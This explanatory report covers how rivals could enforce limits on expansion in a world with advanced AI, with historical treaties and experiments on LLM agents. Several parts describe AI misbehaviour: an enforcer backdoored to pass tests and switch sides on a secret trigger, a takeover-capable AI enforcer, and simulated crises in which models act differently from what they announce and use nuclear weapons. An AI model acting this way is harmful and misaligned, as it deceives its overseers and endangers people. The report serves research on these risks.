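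Hostage assets would give B more time to respond. Each party would leave something valuable where the other could destroy it. As a precedent, Forethought cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences so that each side remained vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons. It also mentions Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in which rivals keep the ability to disable each other's AI projects.

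In the bargaining example, suppose A would also lose hostages worth 2 units in a war. A would then need an 80 per cent chance of winning before it preferred to fight. For that, it would have to be four times B's size instead of 1.5 times, and the breakout time would rise from 0.585 doublings to two.

Holding hostages requires no separate enforcer that could be captured, but hostages lose their value as their owner grows. If half of A's industry is hostage and A's total industry then quadruples through growth elsewhere, the hostages make up an eighth of the total. AI systems can also copy themselves, so a data centre full of them makes a poor hostage unless the hardware is hard to replace. Weapons that can destroy hostages may also be useful in a surprise attack.

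Alternatively, the parties could jointly maintain a reserve force. It would have to be stronger than any one violator by the time it arrived, but weaker than all the parties together so that they could stop it from taking over. If n parties each have 1 unit of strength, a violator's strength doubles every T, and responding takes time d, the reserve needs between 2^(d/T) and n units. With two parties, yearly doubling and a six-month delay, that means between 1.4 and 2 units, so the reserve would hold at least 41 per cent of the total strength. With ten parties it would need only about 12 per cent. If the delay were longer than one doubling time for two parties, or 3.3 for ten, no reserve could meet both conditions.

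The calculation assumes that strength depends on size and that the parties would unite against a rebellious reserve. The outcome would also depend on who supplied the forces. In a Forethought podcast, the researchers discuss why the United States might have about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once SpaceX's Starship is flying. A reserve in space would then consist mostly of American forces, even if it were not formally American.

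### Penalties that need no decision

Automatic penalties would avoid delays from arguing about whether a violation has occurred. Forethought describes AI systems that retaliate in proportion to the violation, even when retaliation no longer benefits anyone. It compares them to "Dead Hand", a Soviet system for ensuring a nuclear response, but considers them much less crude. Parties could also use machinery that punishes its own owner, like the automatic factory shutdown considered earlier, but Forethought notes that other parties may find it hard to confirm that the machinery will work as claimed.

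False alarms could be a serious problem. If monitors checked 1,000 sites every day for ten years, they would make about 3.65 million checks. An error rate of one in a million would still trigger three or four penalties against innocent parties. An enemy might also fake a violation to trigger one. Automatic responses should therefore be small and reversible at first, such as cutting power to a factory for a week.

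Small penalties may not deter an actor that wants everything. Suppose an actor values each additional unit of resources equally, holds a share s of the total, and will win the rest if it cheats successfully but lose everything if it fails. Cheating benefits it on average if its chance of success is greater than s. To deter cheating among equal parties, enforcement must therefore stop more than half of attempts if there are two parties and more than 90 per cent if there are ten. A larger group can support a reserve more easily but needs more reliable detection.

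### A jointly built enforcer

The most ambitious proposal comes from Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. It suggests that rivals with different values could agree on a compromise, jointly design AI systems that embody it, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. Each party could then rely on systems they had all inspected instead of trusting the others' promises.

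Human police forces and armies can take bribes, stage coups or gradually change their aims. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that an AI institution could be more stable because it could protect its goals by comparing copies and correcting errors, as Shulman expected digital colonists to do. In a dispute, it could start several fresh copies of the original judge, give each the evidence in a different order, and compare their verdicts. If the verdict depended on the order, the institution would know that something was wrong.

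Watching everyone would not necessarily cost much. According to a 2022 estimate, computing power at least similar to a human brain's could be rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, running an AI inspector around the clock at each of a million sites would cost about $88 billion a year. There were only enough chips at the time for a few million such inspectors, but supply could grow.

The argument for long-term stability assumes that the enforcing institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Such an enforcer would itself be the dominant power, and nothing outside it could keep it in check. The parties would be protected only if it had the right goals when they switched it on. They could still resist a weaker enforcer, in the size range calculated for the reserve, if its goals were wrong, but it could lose to a violator that grew quickly.

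Each party would also want to influence who interprets the treaty. Forethought's note on world government points out that the governing board of a joint AI project would probably have the final say wherever the system's written rules were unclear or needed changing. Whoever controlled such a board could control the enforcer without changing its code.

A builder could also sabotage the system during construction by training it to behave well in every test and switch sides when it receives a particular signal. *AGI and Lock-in* discusses inputs that testers cannot produce but the system can recognise, such as the factors of an extremely large number. It suggests supervising the system whenever it meets an unfamiliar input of this kind, and using tools that reveal what it is computing. Such tools are still immature, and the authors say that nobody has solved the alignment problem.

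Forethought returned to the idea in its 2026 paper on early agreements. It argues that a world police force has never been feasible because capturing one would become "the highest-stakes game in town". Rivals that designed an AI enforcer together might be able to make its motives tamper-proof and easy to check. The author is fairly unsure whether resource-sharing agreements of this kind could be enforced, but more hopeful than not. Leaders might still reject the best mechanisms as too strange or untested.

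*Freeing Thucydides*, an online essay, is more optimistic. It accepts that "every verification mechanism is itself something that must be verified", but argues that rivals need only enough certainty to prefer the deal to war. AI systems could train a successor together, inspect each other's weights, or keep the weights in joint custody. The author expects small agreements to grow into a permanent settlement in which a single AI system controls all serious weapons. If the systems that negotiated the settlement were loyal to political leaders instead of their countries, those leaders could take everything from everyone else, and the AI system enforcing the settlement would make that permanent.

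One commenter objected that rising stakes could make the uncertainty intolerable and lead to war before any deal was ready. The essay concedes that faster change makes commitments harder to keep. This is the main weakness of the proposal under rough parity. Building and testing a trustworthy enforcer might take years, and until then the parties would have to rely on inspectors, hostages and the threat of retaliation.

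The enforcer would also need to keep up with technology. Finnveden and his co-authors note that a less capable AI might not understand what a more capable one was doing, so a dominant institution might have to prohibit AI more capable than its own. A treaty limiting factories and the use of sunlight could therefore also restrict AI research.

### After probes have left for other stars

At first, launching an interstellar probe would take so much energy that it would be hard to hide. But if an actor's swarm of solar collectors captured 0.1 per cent of the Sun's light, accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 99 per cent of the speed of light in an hour would use less than a billionth of the swarm's power, and observers could easily miss the launch.

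Most means of enforcement stop working once a probe has launched. Hostages held in the solar system might deter an actor from launching, but they would not restrain a colony that no longer cared what happened there. A reserve based in the solar system would arrive far too late to limit the colony's growth. Inspectors and automatic penalties would have to travel on the probe, and the other parties could check them only before departure.

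A jointly built AI enforcer has the best chance of enforcing limits in other star systems, because the parties could put a copy on every probe. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that separated copies could keep the same goals for millions of years and settle any differences when they met by following rules fixed in advance. Each copy would still need its own factories and weapons at the destination to stop a colony. The simplest solution would be to allow only joint launches and put the enforcer in charge of the first machines to land.

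The enforcer could also send a faster probe after one that left without permission. It would have years to launch the faster probe if the target were distant, but if the target were four light years away, a probe travelling at 0.999c would have to leave within 13 days of one travelling at 0.99c to arrive first. That would give the enforcer almost no time to find out where the first probe was going.

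## Historical cases: how agreements over unclaimed resources and limits on growth have fared

Governments have made agreements to divide unexplored territory, cap each other's fleets and leave most claims to a continent unsettled. Some lasted for generations, while others broke down within a few years.

### A line through unexplored territory

When Columbus returned from the Caribbean in 1493, Portugal and Castile both hoped to gain lands and sea routes whose extent neither knew. In June 1494, at Tordesillas, they agreed on a line from pole to pole, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Castile could take whatever lay west of the line and Portugal whatever lay east.

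Castile and Portugal could not tell exactly where the line set by the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas ran. The treaty provided for a joint voyage to mark it, but the ships never sailed, and navigators had no accurate way of measuring longitude at sea until the 1760s. The treaty also did not set a boundary on the other side of the world. After Ferdinand Magellan's ships reached the Moluccas, the main source of cloves, in 1521, both crowns claimed the islands. Their experts met in 1524 but could not agree. In 1529 Charles V, who ruled Castile and needed money for his wars, sold his claim to Portugal for 350,000 ducats, although the islands were actually in Portugal's half.

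The division remained formally in force until 1750, when the Treaty of Madrid let each crown keep roughly the land its subjects occupied. By then settlers from Brazil had moved far west of the line, where most of present-day Brazil lies.

The agreement lasted partly because Portugal cared most about the route around Africa to India, while Castile cared most about the islands Columbus had found. Neither knew what its half contained, so neither could complain that it had the worse one. Ignorance would help rivals in space less, because astronomers have measured the Sun's output and the mass of every planet.

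The treaty bound only its signatories. France, England and the Dutch Republic ignored it and took land on both sides of the line. The people who already lived there had never agreed to it.

### Berlin and effective occupation

In the early 1880s several European governments wanted the trade of the Congo and Niger rivers and feared that a rival would shut them out. Fourteen governments met in Berlin from November 1884 to February 1885. No African ruler took part. The governments agreed on free trade in the Congo basin and on a rule for new claims along the African coast. A state that took territory there had to notify the others and keep enough authority on the ground to protect existing rights. Lawyers call the second requirement effective occupation.

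European governments drew most of Africa's borders after the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, usually through agreements between two governments, although people often suppose that the delegates drew them at the conference. Europeans controlled about a tenth of the continent in 1870 and about nine tenths by 1914.

The rush for African territory began before the Berlin Conference set the rule of effective occupation. Britain had occupied Egypt in 1882, and Germany had already begun claiming territory. The rule covered only coasts and required less of a state that declared a protectorate. But governments soon invoked the same principle inland, which gave each of them a reason to send expeditions to places it did not yet need, in case a rival got there first. Historians still disagree about how much difference this made.

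Arriving first gave a claimant little advantage without the force to defend the claim. In July 1898 a French officer, Jean-Baptiste Marchand, reached Fashoda on the upper Nile with about 150 men after a two-year journey. Herbert Kitchener arrived two months later with gunboats and around 1,500 men, and in November France ordered Marchand to leave. If the rivals were roughly equal in strength, a late arrival could not count on the other side giving way.

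The signatories of the 1885 Berlin Act relied on notifications to check compliance and appointed no inspectors. They never set up the international commission they had planned for the Congo River. In the 1890s King Leopold II of Belgium, who ruled the Congo as his private possession, broke the act's promise of free trade by creating monopolies. Forced labour under his rule contributed to a vast number of deaths, probably millions. Other governments took more than a decade to force him out. Italy seized Libya from the Ottoman Empire, another signatory, in 1911 and 1912. In 1914 the First World War spread to the Congo basin, which the signatories had hoped to keep neutral. They replaced most of the act in 1919.

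### What a race for property costs

Effective occupation is a form of first possession, the rule that whoever occupies or captures something first owns it. *Original Assignment of Private Property*, a survey of the economics of ownership, cites Anderson and Hill's *The Race for Property Rights* (1990) among many studies that criticise first possession as inefficient. People who race for property arrive too early and use up much of its value in the race to claim it.

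Suppose a plot of land will be worth 100 units once a railway reaches it. Until then it earns nothing, and anyone who claims it must live on it at a cost of 10 units a year. A settler who arrives with the railway would gain 100 units, but someone else can arrive a year earlier and still gain 90. If the settlers all have the same costs, they will keep arriving earlier until one comes ten years early and spends the whole 100 units on waiting.

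Less is wasted when the racers' costs differ. If A can hold the plot for 5 units a year and B needs 10, B will arrive at most ten years early. A has to arrive just before that, so it spends about 50 units and keeps the other 50. The closer the rivals' costs are, the more of the prize they use up, so this kind of race is most wasteful at rough parity.

The American government held literal races for land. On 22 April 1889, about 50,000 people rushed into part of Oklahoma to claim roughly 12,000 plots on land that Native American nations had given up under pressure. Some had slipped in beforehand and hidden until the start. For another opening in 1901, the government held a lottery instead, which removed the reward for arriving early. More than 160,000 people registered for 13,000 plots.

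*Original Assignment of Private Property* also distinguishes between owning a stock and owning a flow. The owner of a lake owns its future fish too and can wait to catch them, but someone who owns only the fish they catch has a reason to get to them before anybody else does. A race for flows wastes resources until the stock runs out, rather than only at the start, as a race for stocks does.

### Capping the growth of navies

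After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning large new fleets of battleships. Japan's navy took about 30 per cent of the government's spending in 1921. In Washington in February 1922, the three countries, along with France and Italy, agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to limit the total tonnage of their fleets.

| | Capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), tons | Relative size | Aircraft carriers, tons |
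|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage. Its planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed to be 1.5 times as strong as the defender. At 70 per cent, the American fleet would have been only 1.43 times the size of Japan's, but at 60 per cent it was 1.67 times. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's messages to its delegation and knew that Japan would settle for 60 per cent. Japan accepted that figure, and in return the United States and Britain agreed not to build new bases or fortifications in much of the Pacific.

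The treaty did not provide for inspections. Governments exchanged details of each new ship, and naval attachés watched the shipyards. This worked well for counting battleships, which took several years to build in the open, but less well for checking the tonnage of smaller ships. In 1936 the Italian heavy cruiser Gorizia docked at Gibraltar for repairs, and British engineers found that it was well over the permitted 10,000 tons.

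The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also shifted competition to what it did not limit. It capped the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies built more of them until Britain, the United States and Japan agreed on further limits in London in 1930. The 1922 treaty let Japan and the United States convert some unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, which proved more important than battleships in the Second World War.

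Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. Many Japanese officers had always resented the treaty for allowing Japan a smaller fleet than the United States or Britain, and they gained influence over the government after the invasion of Manchuria in 1931. Yet the cap had favoured Japan, because the American economy was several times the size of Japan's and could have supported a much bigger fleet. In 1940 Congress authorised about 1.3 million tons of new warships in a single law, more than four times Japan's entire allowance for capital ships under the treaty. Japan thus left a cap that was holding back a stronger rival, although in theory a rising side has the strongest reason to leave.

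### What inspectors and satellites could check

Later arms agreements had better means of verification. In July 1962 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific. Byers and Boley (2023) write in *Space Security* that the explosion disabled six satellites belonging to the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. A year later the same three countries banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Byers and Boley write that states have complied fully ever since because the ban serves the interests of every modern military and space agency.

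In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the Soviet Union and the United States each agreed to deploy no more than 200 interceptors, at no more than two sites. They checked compliance with reconnaissance satellites, and the treaty barred each side from interfering with the other's. The cap held for 30 years, until the American government, which wanted missile defences, withdrew in 2002. Byers and Boley suggest that the resulting uncertainty may have contributed to China's decision to destroy a satellite in a test in 2007.

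Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, an arrangement that ended as planned in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that broke the treaty, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. This five-year delay was tolerable because a few dozen additional missiles could not overturn the balance between two large nuclear arsenals. An industry that doubled every year, however, would grow 32-fold in five years.

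### Leaving Antarctica unsettled

By the 1940s seven states had claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine sailors fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The Soviet Union and the United States recognised none of these claims and reserved the right to make their own.

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. It bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions. Under Article IV, states keep their existing claims but may not make new ones, and nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim. Any member with a vote can send inspectors to any station at any time, and governments have done so since 1963.

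The Antarctic Treaty came into force in 1961 and has lasted 65 years. Britain and Argentina remained members while they fought the Falklands War in 1982, and they kept the fighting north of the treaty area.

Article IV is close to the opposite of the Berlin rule. A government that builds an Antarctic station gains no legal title, so it has no legal reason to build one before a rival does. Some governments still place stations with future claims in mind because they doubt the rule will last forever.

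The treaty's members have also never had to give up a resource that they badly wanted and could easily reach. Thick ice covers nearly all of the land, and mining there would cost far more than elsewhere. In 1988 the members agreed on rules for mining, but Australia and France refused to ratify them. In 1991 the members banned mining instead, and from 2048 any voting member may ask for a review of the ban.

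A similar rule would help less with self-replicating industry. A factory on Mercury might build many more factories from the rock around it, which an Antarctic research station cannot do. Its owner would then grow stronger whether or not anyone recognised a claim to the site.

### Who may take what in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the basis of the present rules. It forbids states to appropriate any part of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, whether by claiming sovereignty or by use or occupation. Governments must authorise and supervise their companies' activities in space and are responsible for them. States with bases on the Moon must open them to visitors from other states, but only with notice and on a reciprocal basis, so these visits would be a weaker check than Antarctic inspections. *Outer Space Treaty*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives the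 number of parties as 118. They include China, Russia and the United States, and any party can leave on a year's notice.

The Outer Space Treaty's ban on claiming territory is settled, but the treaty has no rule on extracted material, so it is unclear whether someone who mines an asteroid owns the ore.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls the resources of the Moon and other bodies in the solar system the common heritage of mankind, and it commits its parties to create an international regime for mining once mining is about to become possible. Spacehubs Africa's *International Collaboration* recounts that the agreement came into force only in 1984, after Austria became the fifth country to ratify it. Fewer than 20 states are parties, and China, Russia and the United States are not among them. Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty* reports that Saudi Arabia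 left in January 2024 without giving a reason.

The United States has taken the opposite approach. In 2015 Congress gave American citizens the right to own and sell resources they extract in space, while denying any claim to the celestial bodies themselves. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries launched in 2020, extend this view to a much larger group. Signatories affirm that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". They also commit to transparency and non-interference in one another's activities.

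The Artemis Accords passed 75 signatories in September 2026, as Dooren (2026) reported in *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories*. Vietnam has since become the 78th, according to NASA. China and Russia have not signed. The Accords are political commitments, so a signatory that broke them would not be breaking a treaty.

In the economists' terms, this position gives miners the flow but not the stock. A company could own every tonne it had dug out of an asteroid but not the tonnes still in the ground, so it would have a reason to dig quickly. The Accords provide for safety zones, areas around a site where others should coordinate with the operator before they start work. These zones are supposed to be temporary and to leave access open, but one that an operator kept for decades around the best ridge on the Moon would be hard to distinguish from ownership.

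A working group of the UN's committee on outer space is seeking rules that both camps can accept. The Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025) reports that states broadly agreed on non-appropriation, peaceful use and the continuing relevance of the Outer Space Treaty, but not on mining. The October 2025 draft included a possible principle that extraction is not inherently appropriation. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) lists this among four proposed principles that had not yet reached a "common understanding". Several phrases in the principle were still in square brackets, which mark disputed wording.

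In April 2026 the group's chair told delegates that governments would receive a consolidated draft by early September and that up to six more meetings would follow. His report, in the United Nations transcript *Outer Space*, gives 2027 as the target for consensus. The committee decides by consensus, so a single determined state can block a text. The result would be a set of recommended principles. The plan does not provide for dividing the resources or limiting how fast anyone extracts them.

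### First come, first served in orbit

Satellites need radio frequencies as well as orbits, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, keeps a register of both. A government files a plan for its operator, and anyone who files later must generally coordinate with the earlier system and avoid interfering with it. Nearly every state belongs to the ITU and accepts this procedure.

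Filing costs far less than building satellites, so governments have an incentive to file for more than they need. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites. To discourage hoarding, the ITU requires operators to begin using their frequencies within seven years. Under a rule adopted in 2019, a large constellation must also have 10 per cent of its satellites in orbit two years after that deadline, half after five years and all after seven. An operator that falls behind can lose part of its entitlement. These deadlines stop anyone from holding orbits through filings alone, but they favour whoever can launch fastest, much as effective occupation favoured governments that could send expeditions.

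The ITU allocates orbital positions partly by speed, but for part of the spectrum it guarantees every country a position in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. A latecomer can thus keep a small share before it is able to use it. Reserved shares in an agreement among AI blocs could protect a slower party in the same way, provided the faster ones still respected them when it was ready to use its share.

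In 1976 several equatorial states declared that the geostationary orbit above their territory belonged to them. Colombia reaffirmed this in March 2024 in a declaration reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon*. The UK government, which keeps one of the official registers for the Outer Space Treaty, records that France objected in January 2025 to Colombia's interpretation of that treaty. The claim has had little practical effect, because Colombia cannot remove anyone's satellite from the orbit.

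### The dispute over the deep seabed

The deep seabed is the clearest current test of whether a common regime can survive when a powerful state stays outside it. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea created the International Seabed Authority (ISA) to manage minerals beyond national waters on behalf of humanity. The convention's parties are 171 countries and the European Union, according to Alberts and Alegría in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. The United States has not ratified the convention and attends the ISA only as an observer.

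The ISA's system includes a form of "I cut, you choose". Under the convention, an applicant for a site proposes an area large enough for two mines and divides it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority then picks one to reserve, largely for developing countries. The applicant knows the site best, but it gains nothing by making one part worse, since it might be left with that part. Rivals could divide asteroids this way without trusting each other's surveys.

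The International Seabed Authority has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001 but has no rules for commercial mining. Its members ended their annual meeting in the summer of 2026 without agreeing on any, dpa-AFX reported in *Tiefseebergbau*. Delegates made progress on provisions to stop anyone monopolising the seabed, according to IISD's *complexity and controversy dominate talks on deep seabed exploitation rules*. More than 45 states want to halt or delay mining because of the possible damage to the ocean.

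In April 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to speed up permits under a 1980 law that Congress had intended as a stopgap while governments negotiated the convention. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the law, began letting companies apply for exploration and mining rights together. The next day, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, up from 25,000. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) notes that this area partly overlaps areas where the company's other subsidiaries hold ISA contracts. The company has therefore sought rights to some of the same seabed under both the American law and the convention.

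Others have followed. In the main area of interest, between Hawaii and Mexico, Alberts and Alegría find that American applications and licences cover about half as much seabed as the ISA's contracts. Companies filed most of the applications within 18 months, whereas the ISA took 25 years to issue its contracts. Some applications overlap with ISA contracts, areas reserved for developing countries, or one another.

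NOAA told Alberts and Alegría that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas, subject to reasonable regard for other states. The ISA, the European Commission and some Chinese authorities dispute this. In the United States, conservation groups sued over NOAA's certification of an exploration application, accusing the agency of withholding documents from the public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In November 2026 The Metals Company said it expected NOAA's decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

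Nobody has begun mining the deep seabed commercially, so the rules of the International Seabed Authority (ISA) have not failed. But companies rushed to apply as soon as one government offered a faster route, even though almost every other state belongs to the ISA. If The Metals Company starts mining and buyers accept its metal, other states will have less reason to wait for the ISA.

### How far the comparisons reach

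These few cases differ from one another in many ways at once. Antarctica had strong inspection rights, no reward for presence and little worth taking, so we cannot tell from its record which of these mattered most. Famous treaties are also a biased sample, because historians pay less attention to agreements that governments nearly reached. According to Byers and Boley, American and Soviet negotiators reached a preliminary agreement in 1979 to ban the testing and use of anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the two sides never completed the agreement.

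World output also grew slowly under these agreements. By rough estimates, it doubled about once in the 256 years between the Treaty of Tordesillas and the Treaty of Madrid. It grew by less than half while the Washington limits were in force, and it has doubled about three times since the Antarctic Treaty took effect. If industry doubled every year, three doublings would take three years, and the Mercury plan needs about 55 doublings. None of these agreements has had to hold through comparable growth.

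Forethought adds that faster technology does not make human institutions faster. If the events of 1925 to 2025 had happened in ten years, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. On the same scale, the two years' notice Japan gave in 1934 that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty would have been about ten weeks. AI systems could negotiate far more quickly than diplomats, but governments would still need time to approve the result. Forethought therefore recommends starting work early on the legal framework for property claims in space.

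The parties to these agreements also had ties or interests in common. The rulers of Portugal and Castile shared a religion and married into each other's families. Soviet and American leaders disagreed about almost everything else, but they wanted to avoid dying in a nuclear war. AI systems with very different aims might not share even that concern, particularly if they could keep copies of themselves in many places. They might also be unable to join such agreements. The Outer Space Treaty and the Antarctic Treaty are open only to states, and an AI system that answered to no government would have no state to sign for it or supervise it.

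## Experiments with AI agents that share resources and negotiate

Researchers have begun to test how AI systems behave when they share a resource, bargain, or face each other in a crisis. The agents are large language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which read the rules of a game and write their moves. An experimenter can change one rule and rerun the game dozens of times, which nobody can do with real states.

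### Sharing a stock that regrows

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a game in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. The group can therefore take 50 tons a month indefinitely, but the fishery collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. Two other versions, with a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

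The researchers tested 15 models, running each one 15 times across the three versions. Most models destroyed the resource within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, preserved it for the full 12 months in 53 per cent of runs. Without the monthly discussion, the better models overused the resource 22 per cent more. When a newcomer with instructions to maximise its own profit joined a settled group of four, the survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent.

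These models are now old, and many failed because they could not work out the consequences of their catches. Telling them how much the group could take before the stock shrank lengthened survival by four months on average.

Newer models still fail in a harder version of the problem. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of one model a shared energy reserve that regrew fastest when half full. Each agent had surplus electricity by day, needed 10 kilowatt-hours at night, and was told to keep its own supply running. The agents could not talk, punish one another, or see what the others took. The 180 runs lasted 24 rounds each and used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3.

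After using their own stored power, the four agents together need 11 kilowatt-hours a night from the reserve. When the reserve could replace that much, they kept it well stocked. When it could replace at most 9.2, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs at the low reasoning setting. At first, cutting each agent's night-time electricity use by about 5 per cent would have been enough to prevent this. Instead they had to buy power from the grid, nearly all of it in the second half of the game. A higher reasoning setting helped Gemini considerably but not the other two models.

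Rivalry alone does not explain the waste here, although Hanson predicted that uncoordinated races would waste resources. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that selfish players would preserve the reserve if they valued the next round's supply at 95 per cent of the present one's, but drain it if they valued it at 90 per cent. The models behaved like the less patient players, but AI systems that planned over centuries might not make this mistake.

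This game could have enough electricity for every agent only because each needed a fixed amount, so the result may not apply to actors that value each additional unit of a resource as much as the last.

### Rules that agents write for themselves

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents in a fishing game make binding laws. The agents write each law as a short program and vote on it, and the game enforces it automatically. Laws can cap catches, fine members, move savings between them or expel someone. Rehm tested eight models, running each five times in every condition.

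When fish were plentiful, law-making raised the share of runs in which the group lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving from 52.5 to 75 per cent. This difference is not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could feed only four of the five agents, groups with laws succeeded in 2.5 per cent of runs and those without in none.

The agents often proposed expelling a member but rarely voted for it. When the ballot showed who would be expelled, only 1.6 per cent of such proposals passed. In a controlled test of one law, agents approved the expulsion 8 per cent of the time when it would immediately remove a named member, and 55 per cent of the time when it would happen later and the ballot did not show its effect. Rivals might similarly find it easier to accept automatic penalties in advance than to punish a particular party. They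 might also approve a penalty without noticing whom it would affect.

A shared treasury made the choice much easier. When groups facing the shrunken lake started with 100 units in the treasury, they succeeded in 27.5 per cent of runs, usually by redistributing the money and keeping all five members. With extended reasoning, groups succeeded just as often, but only by expelling members. In a race for resources, a fund set aside early could compensate whoever lost most from a limit, so the others would not have to force them to accept it.

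### Contracts and other ways to sustain cooperation

Agents can also bind themselves through contracts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to sustain cooperation in four simple games. Six models, instructed to maximise their own points, made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

One game was the prisoner's dilemma. Both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0, so defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. A contract that makes any defector give the other player 2 points can reverse this. Defecting against a cooperator then brings 1 point instead of 2, and cooperating with a defector brings 2 points, while defecting too brings 1.

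| Arrangement | How it works | Average share of the gains from full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None | The players meet once | 7% |
| Reputation | Partners change each round, and players see their records | 23–32% |
| Repetition | The same partners meet again with 80% probability after each round | 59% |
| Mediation | Players may let a mediator with a published plan act for them | 70% |
| Contract | Players agree on payments that depend on what each does | 80% |

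The agents themselves proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on which to use. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population of users who gradually switched to the models that scored best. The share rose to 99 per cent or more under repetition, mediation and contracts, but fell to about 2 per cent without any of these arrangements. Selection for success thus favoured cooperation only where it also served each player's own interests.

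These results are evidence about how agents use commitments, but they don't test whether anyone could enforce those commitments in a real race. The game enforces every payment automatically, and no player can become strong enough to refuse. Repeated play encourages cooperation because the victim of a defection can retaliate in the next round. An actor that breaks an expansion cap and gains a decisive lead may never face retaliation, so its choice resembles the single meeting, where cooperation almost disappeared.

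*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tested self-interested agents that write their own agreements in a bargaining task, and found that the agents perform poorly when their situations are asymmetric. This would matter most if one side had already begun to pull ahead.

Agents may also have to negotiate with a hidden adversary. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), organisations with different objectives negotiate repeatedly while one of them is secretly hostile. Agents carry trust scores from one game to the next, and the experiment measures how much of the scores' value they fail to use when trying to reach agreement. This is closer to treaty-making than the prisoner's dilemma is, because the parties want different things and must identify a cheat from its record.

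### Simulated crises and arms races

AI agents running simulated states have readily escalated crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five models chose among 27 actions, from negotiation to attack, over 14 simulated days. All were prone to arms races, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. Later tests found large differences between models; for example, Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

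In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, over 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and simultaneously chose what they actually did, which could be different. The game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was accidental.

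Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare, and Gemini was the only model to choose it deliberately. Threats provoked further escalation more often than they made the other side give way. The models never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a minor one to surrender.

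That is a bad sign for bargains in which a rising power must give something up to keep the peace. But every game ended with a winner and a loser, which gave the models little reason to settle.

GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games and lost them all, but in games with a deadline it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75 per cent. This resembles Powell's argument that a side will attack if waiting means certain defeat. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change in behaviour.

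A model's past restraint poorly predicted what it would do at the decisive moment. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on turn 19, shortly before the deadline. Gemini had just cited GPT-5.2's record of backing down and predicted a conventional attack. Claude usually did what it announced when little was at stake, but most of its nuclear moves went further than it had announced. A party that has complied with a cap for years might likewise break it once a single violation could win the race.

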